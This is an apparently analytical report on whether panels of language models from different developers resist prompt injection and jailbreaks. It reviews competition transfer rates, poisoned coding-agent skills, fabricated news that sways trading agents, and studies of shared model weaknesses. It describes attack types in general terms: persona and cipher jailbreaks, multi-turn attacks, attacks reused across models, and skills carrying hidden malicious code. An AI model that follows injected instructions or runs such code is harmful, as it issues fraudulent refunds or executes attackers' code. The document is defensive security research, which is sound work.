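A replayed attack can fail by chance, because a model's responses vary. So the organisers also replayed attacks on the same models those attacks had already beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, about the same as on several of the weaker models, but many did not. Some of these had presumably got into the collection by luck. An attack that works one time in five will sometimes succeed on the one attempt that counts, and will then usually fail when repeated.

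The repeat rate gives a baseline for judging the transfer rate. The retailer could run Opus twice on each email and pay only if both runs approved the same refund. If the repeat rate for Opus is 50%, the bottom of the reported range, the second run would stop half of the attacks that breached the first. The best of the other models, to which 44% of the attacks transfer, would stop only slightly more, at 56%, and the worst, to which 81% transfer, would stop 19%. A second run of Qwen, by contrast, would stop at most about half of the attacks that breach Qwen, while Opus would stop nearly all of them.

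A second model still protects better than a second run of the same model against some attackers. Someone who tests each jailbreak repeatedly can keep only those that work every time. A second run won't stop these, but a different model might. The organisers replayed each attack only once per model, so their figures mix reliable attacks with lucky ones.

Single replays also understate what a persistent attacker can do. In a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

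### What 44 attacks can show

The transfer rates of 44% and 81% are based on very few attacks. If the 44 attacks were independent, the 95% intervals would be 30% to 59% for the lower rate and 67% to 90% for the higher. Neither rate matches a whole number of attacks out of 44, so some models probably received fewer, which would make the intervals slightly wider. The two rates are also the lowest and highest of 14, and noise usually makes the gap between the extremes larger than the gap between the true rates.

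The attacks were probably not independent either. Opus failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the competition's main rounds, so many of the 44 attacks must share a scenario. Some probably share an author too, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity. If the 44 attacks were only as informative as 15 independent ones, the interval around 44% would run from 23% to 68%.

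Even on the more generous assumption, a second model with a veto might stop between about 10% and 70% of the attacks that breach Opus. The figures for attacks on weak models are much more precise. If none of the 276 Qwen attacks worked on Opus, the upper end of the 95% interval for their success rate is 1.3%. The evidence is therefore weakest for an organisation that already uses a strong model and wants to know how much protection a second would add.

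### The 2025 competition and models from one developer

The 2025 competition had already found that attacks on robust models transfer best. Its organisers selected up to five attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, using a stricter automated judge than during the competition. They tested the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models, including some that the participants had never attacked. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's tests, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks transfer between models. According to Gray Swan, success rates during the competition ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model.

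*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, giving as examples Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The results for one attack template fit this pattern. It succeeded on 58%, 50% and 45% of the forbidden behaviours on three of Google's Gemini models, compared with 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. However, this is only one template, and the gap between 45% and 33% is small enough that the Gemini models may simply have been weaker.

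The 2026 results make the role of the developer harder to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only other model for which attacks that had beaten it succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time. This could reflect weaknesses shared by Anthropic's models, but Sonnet was also among the most robust models, and attacks that beat robust models generally transfer well. The 143 attacks that had beaten Claude Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, succeeded on Opus less than 10% of the time, which suggests that sharing a developer is not enough to produce high transfer. The 2025 finding is a reason to test two models from one developer with extra care, but neither competition separates the effect of a shared developer from that of similar robustness.

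### Poisoned skills for coding agents

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, April 2026) seems to give a far more favourable picture of mixing. Programming agents can download "skills", packages of instructions and example code, from public marketplaces. Qu, Deng and colleagues produced 1,070 skills that contained hidden malicious code and gave each one to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax's M2.5. Sonnet let through 144 of the skills, GLM 180 and MiniMax 219. Only 17 got past all three.

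The paper counts a skill as a bypass if the agent either wrote code containing the malicious part or ran it. Many of the bypasses therefore did no damage in the test. Sonnet ran the malicious code from 25 skills, GLM from 26 and MiniMax from 142, and only one skill was common to all three. The paper is not entirely clear on whether the 17 include that skill, so the total may be 18.

The 17 joint bypasses are many fewer than any model's own total, but more than independent failures would produce. If the three models failed independently, the expected number would be

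1,070 × (144/1,070) × (180/1,070) × (219/1,070) ≈ 5.

The actual count, 17, is more than three times as high. If the skills were unrelated, chance alone would produce a count of at least 17 less than once in 50,000 such tests. But the skills were related, because the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 expand 81 handwritten examples into the full set, so the evidence for correlated failures is weaker than that calculation suggests. It still supports the same conclusion as the competitions. Only one skill was run by all three models, which is too few to assess correlation in the more harmful outcome.

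Qu and colleagues conclude that using several models reduces the attack surface from 13–20% to below 2%. That is correct if each of the three models has a veto, but they also attribute the benefit to "ensemble voting". Two failures can defeat a majority vote, so its failure rate would be higher than the 1.6% (17 of 1,070) for a veto panel.

The 1.6% also can't be compared directly with the competition's transfer rates of 44–81%, because it is a share of all the skills and counts only those that beat all three models. Of the 144 skills that beat Sonnet, 17, or 11.8%, also beat both of the others. If the other two models failed independently on those skills, a transfer rate of about 34% to each would produce that result. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between roughly 34% and 44–81%, a much smaller gap.

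How the researchers confirmed bypasses may account for some of what remains. They reran each apparent bypass at least three times and kept only those that a majority of runs confirmed. This removes lucky successes, which the competition left in. But the paper doesn't mention rerunning skills that a model refused the first time, so an attacker who could try again might get more than 17 skills past all three models.

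All three models ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which has its own protections. If those protections blocked some skills for every model, the results would make the models look more alike than they are. The choice of agent also greatly affected the individual rates. GLM ran the malicious code from 26 skills in Claude Code and from 290 in OpenHands, an open-source agent without comparable protections. That elevenfold difference is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the three models inside Claude Code, though the two agents also differ in other ways.

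Some of the failures to attack may not reflect good judgement either. In one example that the paper classes as a refusal, GLM objected that it lacked permission to read a file and asked the user to clarify the task. It had noticed a mismatch between the task and the skill but did not identify the malicious code. The outcome might have been different if the user had answered and granted permission.

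### False news and trading agents

The attacks discussed so far insert instructions or code that the agent should not follow. An attacker can also leave the agent's instructions alone and give it false information. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this on agents that read financial news and decide whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's decision. On the study's main agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, fabricated information succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for attempts to override the agent's instructions.

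The researchers then placed fabricated items among ordinary headlines and showed them to four models from three developers. The items swayed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 46% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 60% and GPT-4.1-mini in 70%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 72%. These rates are higher than a random sample of fabricated news would produce, because the researchers had picked the 12 items that worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Yet the items swayed GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more often than they swayed GPT-4o-mini.

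The study reports how often attacks succeeded against each model, but not how often several models failed in the same trial. For some pairs, the individual rates are enough to calculate a minimum for how often both failed. If 70% of trials sway one model and 72% sway another, at least 42% must sway both (70 + 72 − 100). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the minimum is 18% and the maximum is 46%. The rate at which all four models failed together could be from 0% to 46%. If the models failed independently, it would be about 14%.

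Each rate comes from 108 trials, but these covered only three stocks, with 12 items per stock and three repetitions of each item. If the repetitions mostly gave the same answer, there were effectively 36 trials, and the 95% interval around Claude's 46% rate would run from 31% to 62%.

The way a test presents an attack can make its results misleading. When the researchers added the same items at the end of the news under a label that marked them as adversarial, Claude's rate fell to 0%, while the rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini changed little or not at all. Someone who had run only the labelled test would have concluded that adding Claude with a veto stopped every attack, even though real attackers don't label their posts.

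On a different set of five strong attacks, GPT-5, a more capable reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of cases, about as often as GPT-4o (44%). Changing how several agents worked together had a larger effect. Attacks succeeded about 75% of the time when the agents debated as equals, but 9% of the time when several analysts reported to one agent that made the decision.

The refund assistant faces the same kind of attack when a customer emails a false claim that an item arrived broken. The email contains no hostile instruction for a model to detect, so models from two developers may well both treat the claim as true. The carrier's delivery record would help the retailer more than having a second model check the same email.

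### How the selection of attacks changes the result

The transfer rate between two models can be high or low depending on which attacks researchers include. Suppose someone runs 1,000 attacks against models A and B. 900 of the attacks are weak and succeed against each model 1% of the time, while the other 100 are strong and succeed against each model 60% of the time. For any given attack, the result on A doesn't affect the result on B.

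| Attacks included | Beat A | Beat both | Transfer rate | Expected to beat both if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 6.9% | 3.6% | 52% | 0.5% |
| Only the 100 strong ones | 60% | 36% | 60% | 36% |

In the full set, the models fail together more than seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent, only because some attacks are stronger than others. Among the strong attacks, their failures look perfectly independent, even though 60% of those attacks transfer. So neither a high transfer rate nor a large excess over independence shows that two models share a specific flaw. The joint failure rate also differs tenfold between the two rows, even though the models are the same.

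One reason to be careful when comparing the studies is that they selected attacks differently. The competition replayed only attacks that had already beaten at least one model, and the trading study used items that had worked best on one agent. The coding-agent study counted every skill it had produced, including the many that beat no model. The first row of the table is closer to what an organisation would face if it expects mostly crude, copied attacks. If it expects skilled attackers, the second row is closer, and it should not apply a joint failure rate of 1.6% to them.

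*CounterSteer* (2026) replayed injection attacks that people had optimised against other models on two unrelated open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Most failed, but 62 beat both models, compared with the 8 expected if the attacks had succeeded on each model independently. One class of attack accounted for 90–97% of the successes on each model, while most of the remaining attacks were of types that transferred only about 0.4% of the time. A low average transfer rate can therefore hide a small group of attacks that beat both models, which are the ones an attacker would keep.

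The transfer rate also depends on the application's own instructions. In the same work, the test scenarios warned the model to ignore injected instructions. Without these warnings, the transfer rate rose from 7% to about 25%. Two teams could therefore replay identical attacks on identical models and report rates that differ more than threefold.

### Whether attackers reused their texts

Participants in the competitions could attack several models, so anyone who found a text that worked on one had good reason to try it on others. In the 2026 competition, the organisers removed duplicates only when the same text had worked on the same model in the same scenario. A text that had worked on two models could therefore enter the collection twice, once for each. When the organisers replayed it, they would find transfer that the participant had already checked for. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge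 that reuse may have inflated their figures.

They also found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from a single participant, that covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and the organisers warned that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants arrived with attacks that had already worked elsewhere.

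How much this matters depends on the attacker. If someone develops a jailbreak on only one model and it leaks, its chance of working on another model is probably lower than the competition's transfer rates. If the attacker can open accounts with both developers and test every text on both models, the organisation should expect the attacker to reuse texts across them. In the coding-agent study, the researchers generated the skills without adapting them to any of the three models, so the study avoids this problem but shows little about an attacker who does adapt them.

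### Figures for newer models

The models in these studies are already dated, and old attacks tend to work less often on newer models. In the 2026 replays, 45% of the collection worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison disadvantages the older model because 344 of the attacks had originally worked against it. But even if all 344 had worked again, the other attacks would have succeeded against it 37% of the time, more than double the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. This shows progress against attacks that people wrote for earlier models, but participants who attacked Gemini 3 Pro directly might have done much better.

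The competition has continued, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists one round in late 2025 and five in 2026, the last in August. However, the matrix from Dziemian and colleagues still appears to be the most recent public one, and published figures for newer models are mostly success rates. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

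If those rates came from the same attacks, at most a tenth of the attacks that succeeded against Sol could also have succeeded against Opus 5. The share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 and also succeeded against Sol could be anything from 0% to 100%. For a retailer that already used Opus 5, adding a second model with a veto could lower the attack success rate by at most two percentage points, and without a transfer rate the retailer could not tell how much of that reduction to expect.

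Even the ranking of models can change with the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models in the July figures, with a rate of 43.9%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Luna was the strongest in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, at 2.94% compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July figures allow 15 attempts and OpenAI's are average success rates, which explains the difference in size but not the change in ranking.

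Tests that replay old jailbreak texts also miss attackers who reuse a method rather than a text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an automated attacker trained against one model also succeeded against OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna without further training. Such an attacker can write new text for each model, so two models may both be vulnerable to it even if no single text works on both. To get past a panel in which any model can veto, the attacker would still need one text that works on every member.

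## Choosing models that fail on different attacks

On a veto panel, a good partner for model A resists the attacks that get past A. Only testing the two models together can confirm this, but 20 candidate models make 190 pairs, and few organisations could test them all. The obvious shortcut is to pick models from different developers, though whether this works depends on why models share weaknesses.

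### Why one text can beat separately built models

A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, and computes its answer from them. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He proposed that jailbreaks exploit flaws in these representations. If so, models that represent prompts in similar ways should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, whoever built them. The researchers tested this on 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

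They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak methods from an existing benchmark to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. An AI judge scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for full help with the harmful request. A prompt's strength against a model was its average score over the ten answers. A prompt counted as a breach if any of the ten answers scored at least 0.5, even if the model refused the other nine times.

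To measure how similar two models were, the researchers set the jailbreaks aside and used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, its "nearest neighbours". They then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either

If two models share an average of 44 out of 100 neighbours, their similarity is 44/(200 − 44), or 0.28. Lists drawn at random would share about one neighbour. The measure works for models of different sizes, but it requires access to their internals, so customers can't use it on closed models.

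The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength against one predicted whether it would breach the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity didn't guarantee different weaknesses. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, giving 15 pairs, four of which were between models from the same family.

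The study measures transfer as the probability that a prompt that breaches the second model scored higher against the first than a prompt that doesn't. Two models can rank attacks in much the same order even if one is breached ten times as often as the other. The study therefore helps explain why jailbreaks transfer, but a panel designer can't use it to work out the joint failure rate, which is the share of attacks that would beat both models.

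### Training one model on another's answers

Something else the models had in common might have caused both the similarity and the transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made some pairs more similar using distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher". They did this for three pairs from different families, including one in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B learned from Google's Gemma 2 27B.

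The teachers answered 52,000 harmless requests and no harmful ones. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the researchers also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, written before the training began.

After one pass through this material, the similarity between Qwen and Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong against the student now also worked better on the teacher. This held for both the benchmark's prompts and new attacks optimised against the student.

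The refusals might explain part of the increase in transfer. If they made the student harder to breach, only better attacks would still have counted as strong against it, and the injection competitions found that attacks that succeed against robust models transfer well anyway. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

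Even so, the experiment gives customers a reason to ask how a model was trained. Training a model on ordinary answers from a competitor's model could make the two share more weaknesses, even if none of those answers are harmful, and customers could not tell this from the model's name.

### Kinds of attack that transfer

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the work, was presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It found that persona-style jailbreaks, which have the model play a character, transferred far more often than those that put the request into a cipher. Its proposed explanation is that attacks in natural language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model.

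A model's ability may also affect which attacks work on it. A small model that can't decode a cipher can't give a harmful answer to the hidden request, so the attack fails for a reason unrelated to safety training. More capable models would then be more likely to share a vulnerability to ciphers. The encrypted prompts that Townsend reported worked on models from both xAI and Google, so a cipher could work on more than one model in an organisation's panel.

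Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish between attacks on a model's input and attacks on its internal representations. They start with two simple networks that produce identical outputs but arrange their internal numbers differently. Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally. A change to the internal numbers, optimised against the first network, has an average effect of zero on the second. The typical size of its effect on the second, as a share of the effect on the first, is about √(2/(πH)), where *H* is the count of internal numbers, or about 1.2% when *H* is 4,096.

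Tests on real language models gave a similar result. The researchers attacked the models by inserting optimised numbers into them instead of text. Attacks made for one model hardly ever worked on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, which the researchers had made by training it further on three different datasets.

The retailer's attackers can only send emails, so they can't use this method. But the result shows how much two models built on the same base still have in common. If two companies each adapt the same open-weight model and sell their versions under different names, an organisation should treat them as one model until tests show otherwise.

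Text attacks on models that also read images had much more varied results. Gupta and colleagues optimised texts against two such models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The same text could succeed 0% of the time on one model and 100% on another. Texts seemed to succeed more often on models built on the same language model as the ones they were optimised against, while sharing the image-processing component made little or no difference.

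Two earlier studies found that images altered with optimised noise to attack one model of this kind did not work against others. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models convert images into internal numbers. The finding may help the retailer, whose customers send photographs of damaged goods, because an image altered this way is less likely than a hostile email to get past two models. It does not cover a photograph of written instructions or a faked picture of a broken item, and the researchers did not test models that learn from text and images together from the start.

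The two groups' results can both be true, though they may seem to conflict. Gupta and colleagues found almost no alignment between the representations of independently developed models, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05, where 1 means the same direction. Angell and colleagues found that such models often represent the same prompts as similar. In the same way, two maps of a city can use different coordinates and still show the same streets next to each other.

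### Whether the developer's name is a good guide

Customers can't inspect the internals of closed models, but they can compare the models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and found that models from the same company choose the same wrong answer more often. The table compares this effect with the agreement between models in general and with the effect of accuracy.

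| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models guessed at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Sharing a company has a small effect compared with the agreement that nearly all pairs show. In the second group, the models' accuracy mattered about six times as much as whether they shared a company. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the estimated effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers could identify base architectures only in the first group, where models with the same one chose the same wrong option 7.6 percentage points more often.

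Some of the agreement beyond random guessing reflects the questions rather than a common origin, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. But individual pairs can still stand out. When both were wrong, two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, giving different wrong answers to only about four of some 3,100 questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. The match does not show what the connection is, but a customer who paired these models for diversity would probably have gained very little.

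In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, proposed a way to estimate difference from ordinary text. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared them with a file-compression program. Such a program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. If *C* is the compressed length, then

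distance = (C(both together) − C(smaller)) ÷ C(larger).

If two answers compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,600 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.6. The researchers repeated the measurement on scrambled copies of the answers and removed the part of the distance that the mix of characters alone could explain. This correction was essential because without it, pairs of models that were further apart had slightly more failures in common.

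They then measured how much more often than chance each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but individually distinguishable from zero on only four. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks.

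On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. Choosing distant models therefore helped substantially on average, but even the most distant pairs failed together more than chance would predict. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning didn't help. Shared failure was 0.141 among pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 among those furthest apart. Someone who compares two chatbots by reading their answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that they fail on different attacks because their answers differ.

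### From ordinary mistakes to breaches

Neither of these studies tested attacks. Giving a wrong answer about chemistry is a different failure from issuing a forbidden refund, and a model can answer questions poorly but still reliably refuse harmful requests. Each developer also does its own safety training, which could make breaches overlap less between models than ordinary mistakes do.

Two models that rarely make the same mistake on a benchmark may still share a weakness that an attacker can find. Benchmark questions are fixed and weren't chosen to defeat a particular pair of models, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that defeat both and reuse the ones that work.

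Angell and colleagues found that similarity between models on harmless prompts predicts whether jailbreaks transfer between them. This is the closest evidence of a link between shared mistakes and shared breaches, and it suggests that ordinary behaviour carries some information about breaches, but the study compared the models' internals rather than their mistakes. None of these works measured both shared mistakes and shared breaches for the same pairs of models, so the strength of the link is unknown. A very high rate of identical mistakes is a good reason to drop a candidate, but a low rate is only a weak reason to choose one.

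### The lesson from N-version programming

Software engineers faced a similar problem with N-version programming, a method proposed in the 1970s. Several teams independently write a program to the same specification, and a vote among the finished programs decides each output. This can make the system much more reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On one million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced many of the joint failures to a few geometric calculations that were hard for all the programmers.

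In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI programming agents. Of the programs produced by 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had the same geometric error. The task required the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

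Changing the agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same agent. Different agents usually ran models from different developers, but two of them ran models from Google.

Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. But most of the difference comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting removes failures that only one program in a group makes, and those that remained seem to come from one shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times. If all 18 had the same fault, about 31% of groups would contain at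 least two of them, and 31% of 419 is about 130, close to the observed average.

A second study, published in July, used a new method and a wider range of tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. They measured how much of the gain expected under independence a majority vote actually achieved:

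share of gain achieved = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

Groups that mixed models achieved a 0.44 share of the reliability gain that independent failures would have produced, whether they had three members or five. For example, if independent failures would raise reliability from 80% to 90%, a share of 0.44 means that the majority vote reaches 84.4%. For groups of programs from a single model, the share was 0.27 with three members and 0.24 with five. Different styles of prompt made almost no difference, so an organisation can't expect much extra protection from giving the same model several sets of instructions. These shares apply to majority votes, not to veto panels.

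Results for particular pairs differed more than those averages. Groups that combined OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the expected gain with three members and 0.69 with five. Mistral's Ministral 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B also came from different developers, but with five members their votes were less reliable than their average program. The most reliable pair, at 97%, combined two OpenAI models but did slightly worse than one of them, GPT-OSS, alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the strongest single model before paying for a group.

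Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to contradict *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, but the two works measure different things. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether programs failed the same tests, while the earlier study checked whether two models that both failed gave the same wrong answer. For a veto panel, it usually matters more whether two models fail on the same attack.

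The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on typical inputs. Part of this difference arises because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the overlap score grows with the number of tests. But if unusual inputs do expose shared weaknesses, attackers would benefit, because they specialise in such inputs.

When the researchers read the faulty programs, they also found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic error. Similarly, two models could each resist the original wording of jailbreaks that work on the other and still share a weakness that a reworded attack would expose.

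### How the type of attack changes the ranking

Models that look strong in one kind of test can look weak in another. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products for AI, published a comparison of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The comparison included single-turn attacks, which consisted of one prompt, and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker responded to the model's replies. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

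| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five Claude models | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

With single prompts, attackers succeeded about as often against GPT-5.4 as against the Claude models, but in conversations they succeeded at least one and a half times as often. Nova 2 Lite did far worse than these models on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversations. The two tests used different prompts, so these results don't show that longer conversations make Nova safer. If Cisco divided its 6,986 multi-turn attacks evenly, each model faced about 466, and Nova's lead of three percentage points over the best Claude model could be chance.

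A model's settings can matter as much as its developer. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. Test results from one setting may therefore not apply if an organisation deploys the other.

Cisco tested jailbreaks typed by a user, not indirect prompt injections, so the retailer can't use these rates as forecasts. The distinction between single prompts and conversations still applies to the retailer's assistant, because an attacker can build up an attack over several emails if the assistant reads the whole thread each time a customer replies.

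As in the trading study, some models fail so often that their failures must overlap. If Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning faced the same multi-turn attacks, at least 61.65% of those attacks must have beaten both (73.35 + 88.30 − 100). A panel of these two models would offer little protection against such attacks, even though they come from different developers.

### A selection procedure

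An organisation should first ask the supplier of each candidate model which base model it was built from, whether it was trained on another developer's outputs, and whether the product runs on another company's model, as Microsoft's Copilot ran on OpenAI's. Suppliers may not answer, or may not know.

The retailer can supplement their replies with a cheap test of the models' ordinary answers. Suppose it gives two models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and both get the same 120 wrong. Choosing the same wrong option on about 60% of those questions would be typical of pairs from the second leaderboard, while 97% would resemble the two related Llama models. Chance can't explain that difference, since the margin of error with 120 questions is about nine points. The normal rate depends on the questions, so the retailer should use ones for which it knows the results of several other pairs. A typical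 result does not establish that the models are unrelated.

Next, the organisation should compare the remaining candidates on each type of attack its product is likely to face. For the refund assistant, these include hostile instructions in a single email, attacks spread over a thread, false claims about an order and altered photographs. A model's average over all types can hide its ability to resist attacks that the other models miss.

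Cisco's figures illustrate this. Suppose an organisation uses GPT-5.4, expects equal numbers of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and wants to add a second model with a veto. For each type of attack, the rate at which both models fail can't exceed the lower of their individual failure rates.

| Panel | Single-turn limit | Multi-turn limit | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13.7% |
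| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite | 2.74% | 7.89% | 5.3% |

Only Nova guarantees an improvement as the partner, because it is strong where GPT-5.4 is weak, although Gemini has a better single-turn rate than Nova. The limit of 5.3% is below 6.7%, the lowest average that any of the Claude models could have achieved alone. These limits assume that both models face the same attacks. They are less certain for conversations, because an attacker may respond differently to a panel's replies than to a single model's. Adding Gemini could also help if it stopped some of the attacks that beat GPT-5.4, but we can't tell from the published rates whether it would.

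This comparison should leave two or three partners worth testing in combination with the model already in use. The test should use the model versions and settings planned for the product. It should also include the strongest candidate run alone and run twice, because a second developer's model is worth adding for security only if it stops attacks that would get past both of these setups.

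## Measuring joint failure and attacking the combined system

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much combined defences fail together, then attacked the combinations. They tested seven safeguards around one model, not models from several developers, so their rates don't predict what a mixed panel would let through. Their method still applies to a veto panel, where any one component can likewise stop an attack. Several of their results show how easily a team could misinterpret its own test.

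The protected model was Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak safety training. The researchers chose a weak model because they could measure overlap between failures only if the defences sometimes failed. An automated attacker attempted 100 harmful requests in three independent runs against each safeguard, adapting its prompts to that safeguard.

Without any safeguard, the attacker succeeded in 74% of attempts. A guard model cut this to 3%. An "aggregator", which runs several altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote, cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference: two filters for unusual text, two classifiers that read the model's internal numbers, and a system prompt that encourages refusal.

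### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three things that a team might mean when it says that two defences fail together.

| Quantity | What the testers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour overlap | Write separate attacks for each defence | Can an attacker get the same forbidden things past each one, using different texts? |
| Joint failure rate | Send every attack, unchanged, to all the defences | How often does one text beat them all? |
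| Assembled breach rate | Write attacks for the complete system | What can an attacker achieve against the product? |

Suppose the retailer's testers try to obtain ten kinds of forbidden refund. They find emails that get all ten past model A, and different emails that get all ten past model B, so the behaviour overlap is complete. They then send each email to the other model and none gets through, so the joint failure rate on those emails is 0%. Finally, they write new emails to get past both models and obtain four of the ten kinds, an assembled breach rate of 40%. All three figures are correct, but only the assembled breach rate describes what a determined attacker could do to the retailer.

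A joint failure rate can also overstate the risk. If B reads only A's summary of an email, an attack that works on both models when each reads the email directly may not work on B through the summary.

### Shared inputs and an undefended control

To measure joint failure, the researchers gathered the final prompts from all their searches, 800 in total, and gave each one to every safeguard. One text filter and one classifier had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Both passed everything on to Vicuna, so their records were identical to Vicuna's own. The researchers could distinguish this from a perfectly shared blind spot because they had also sent the 800 prompts to Vicuna with no safeguard.

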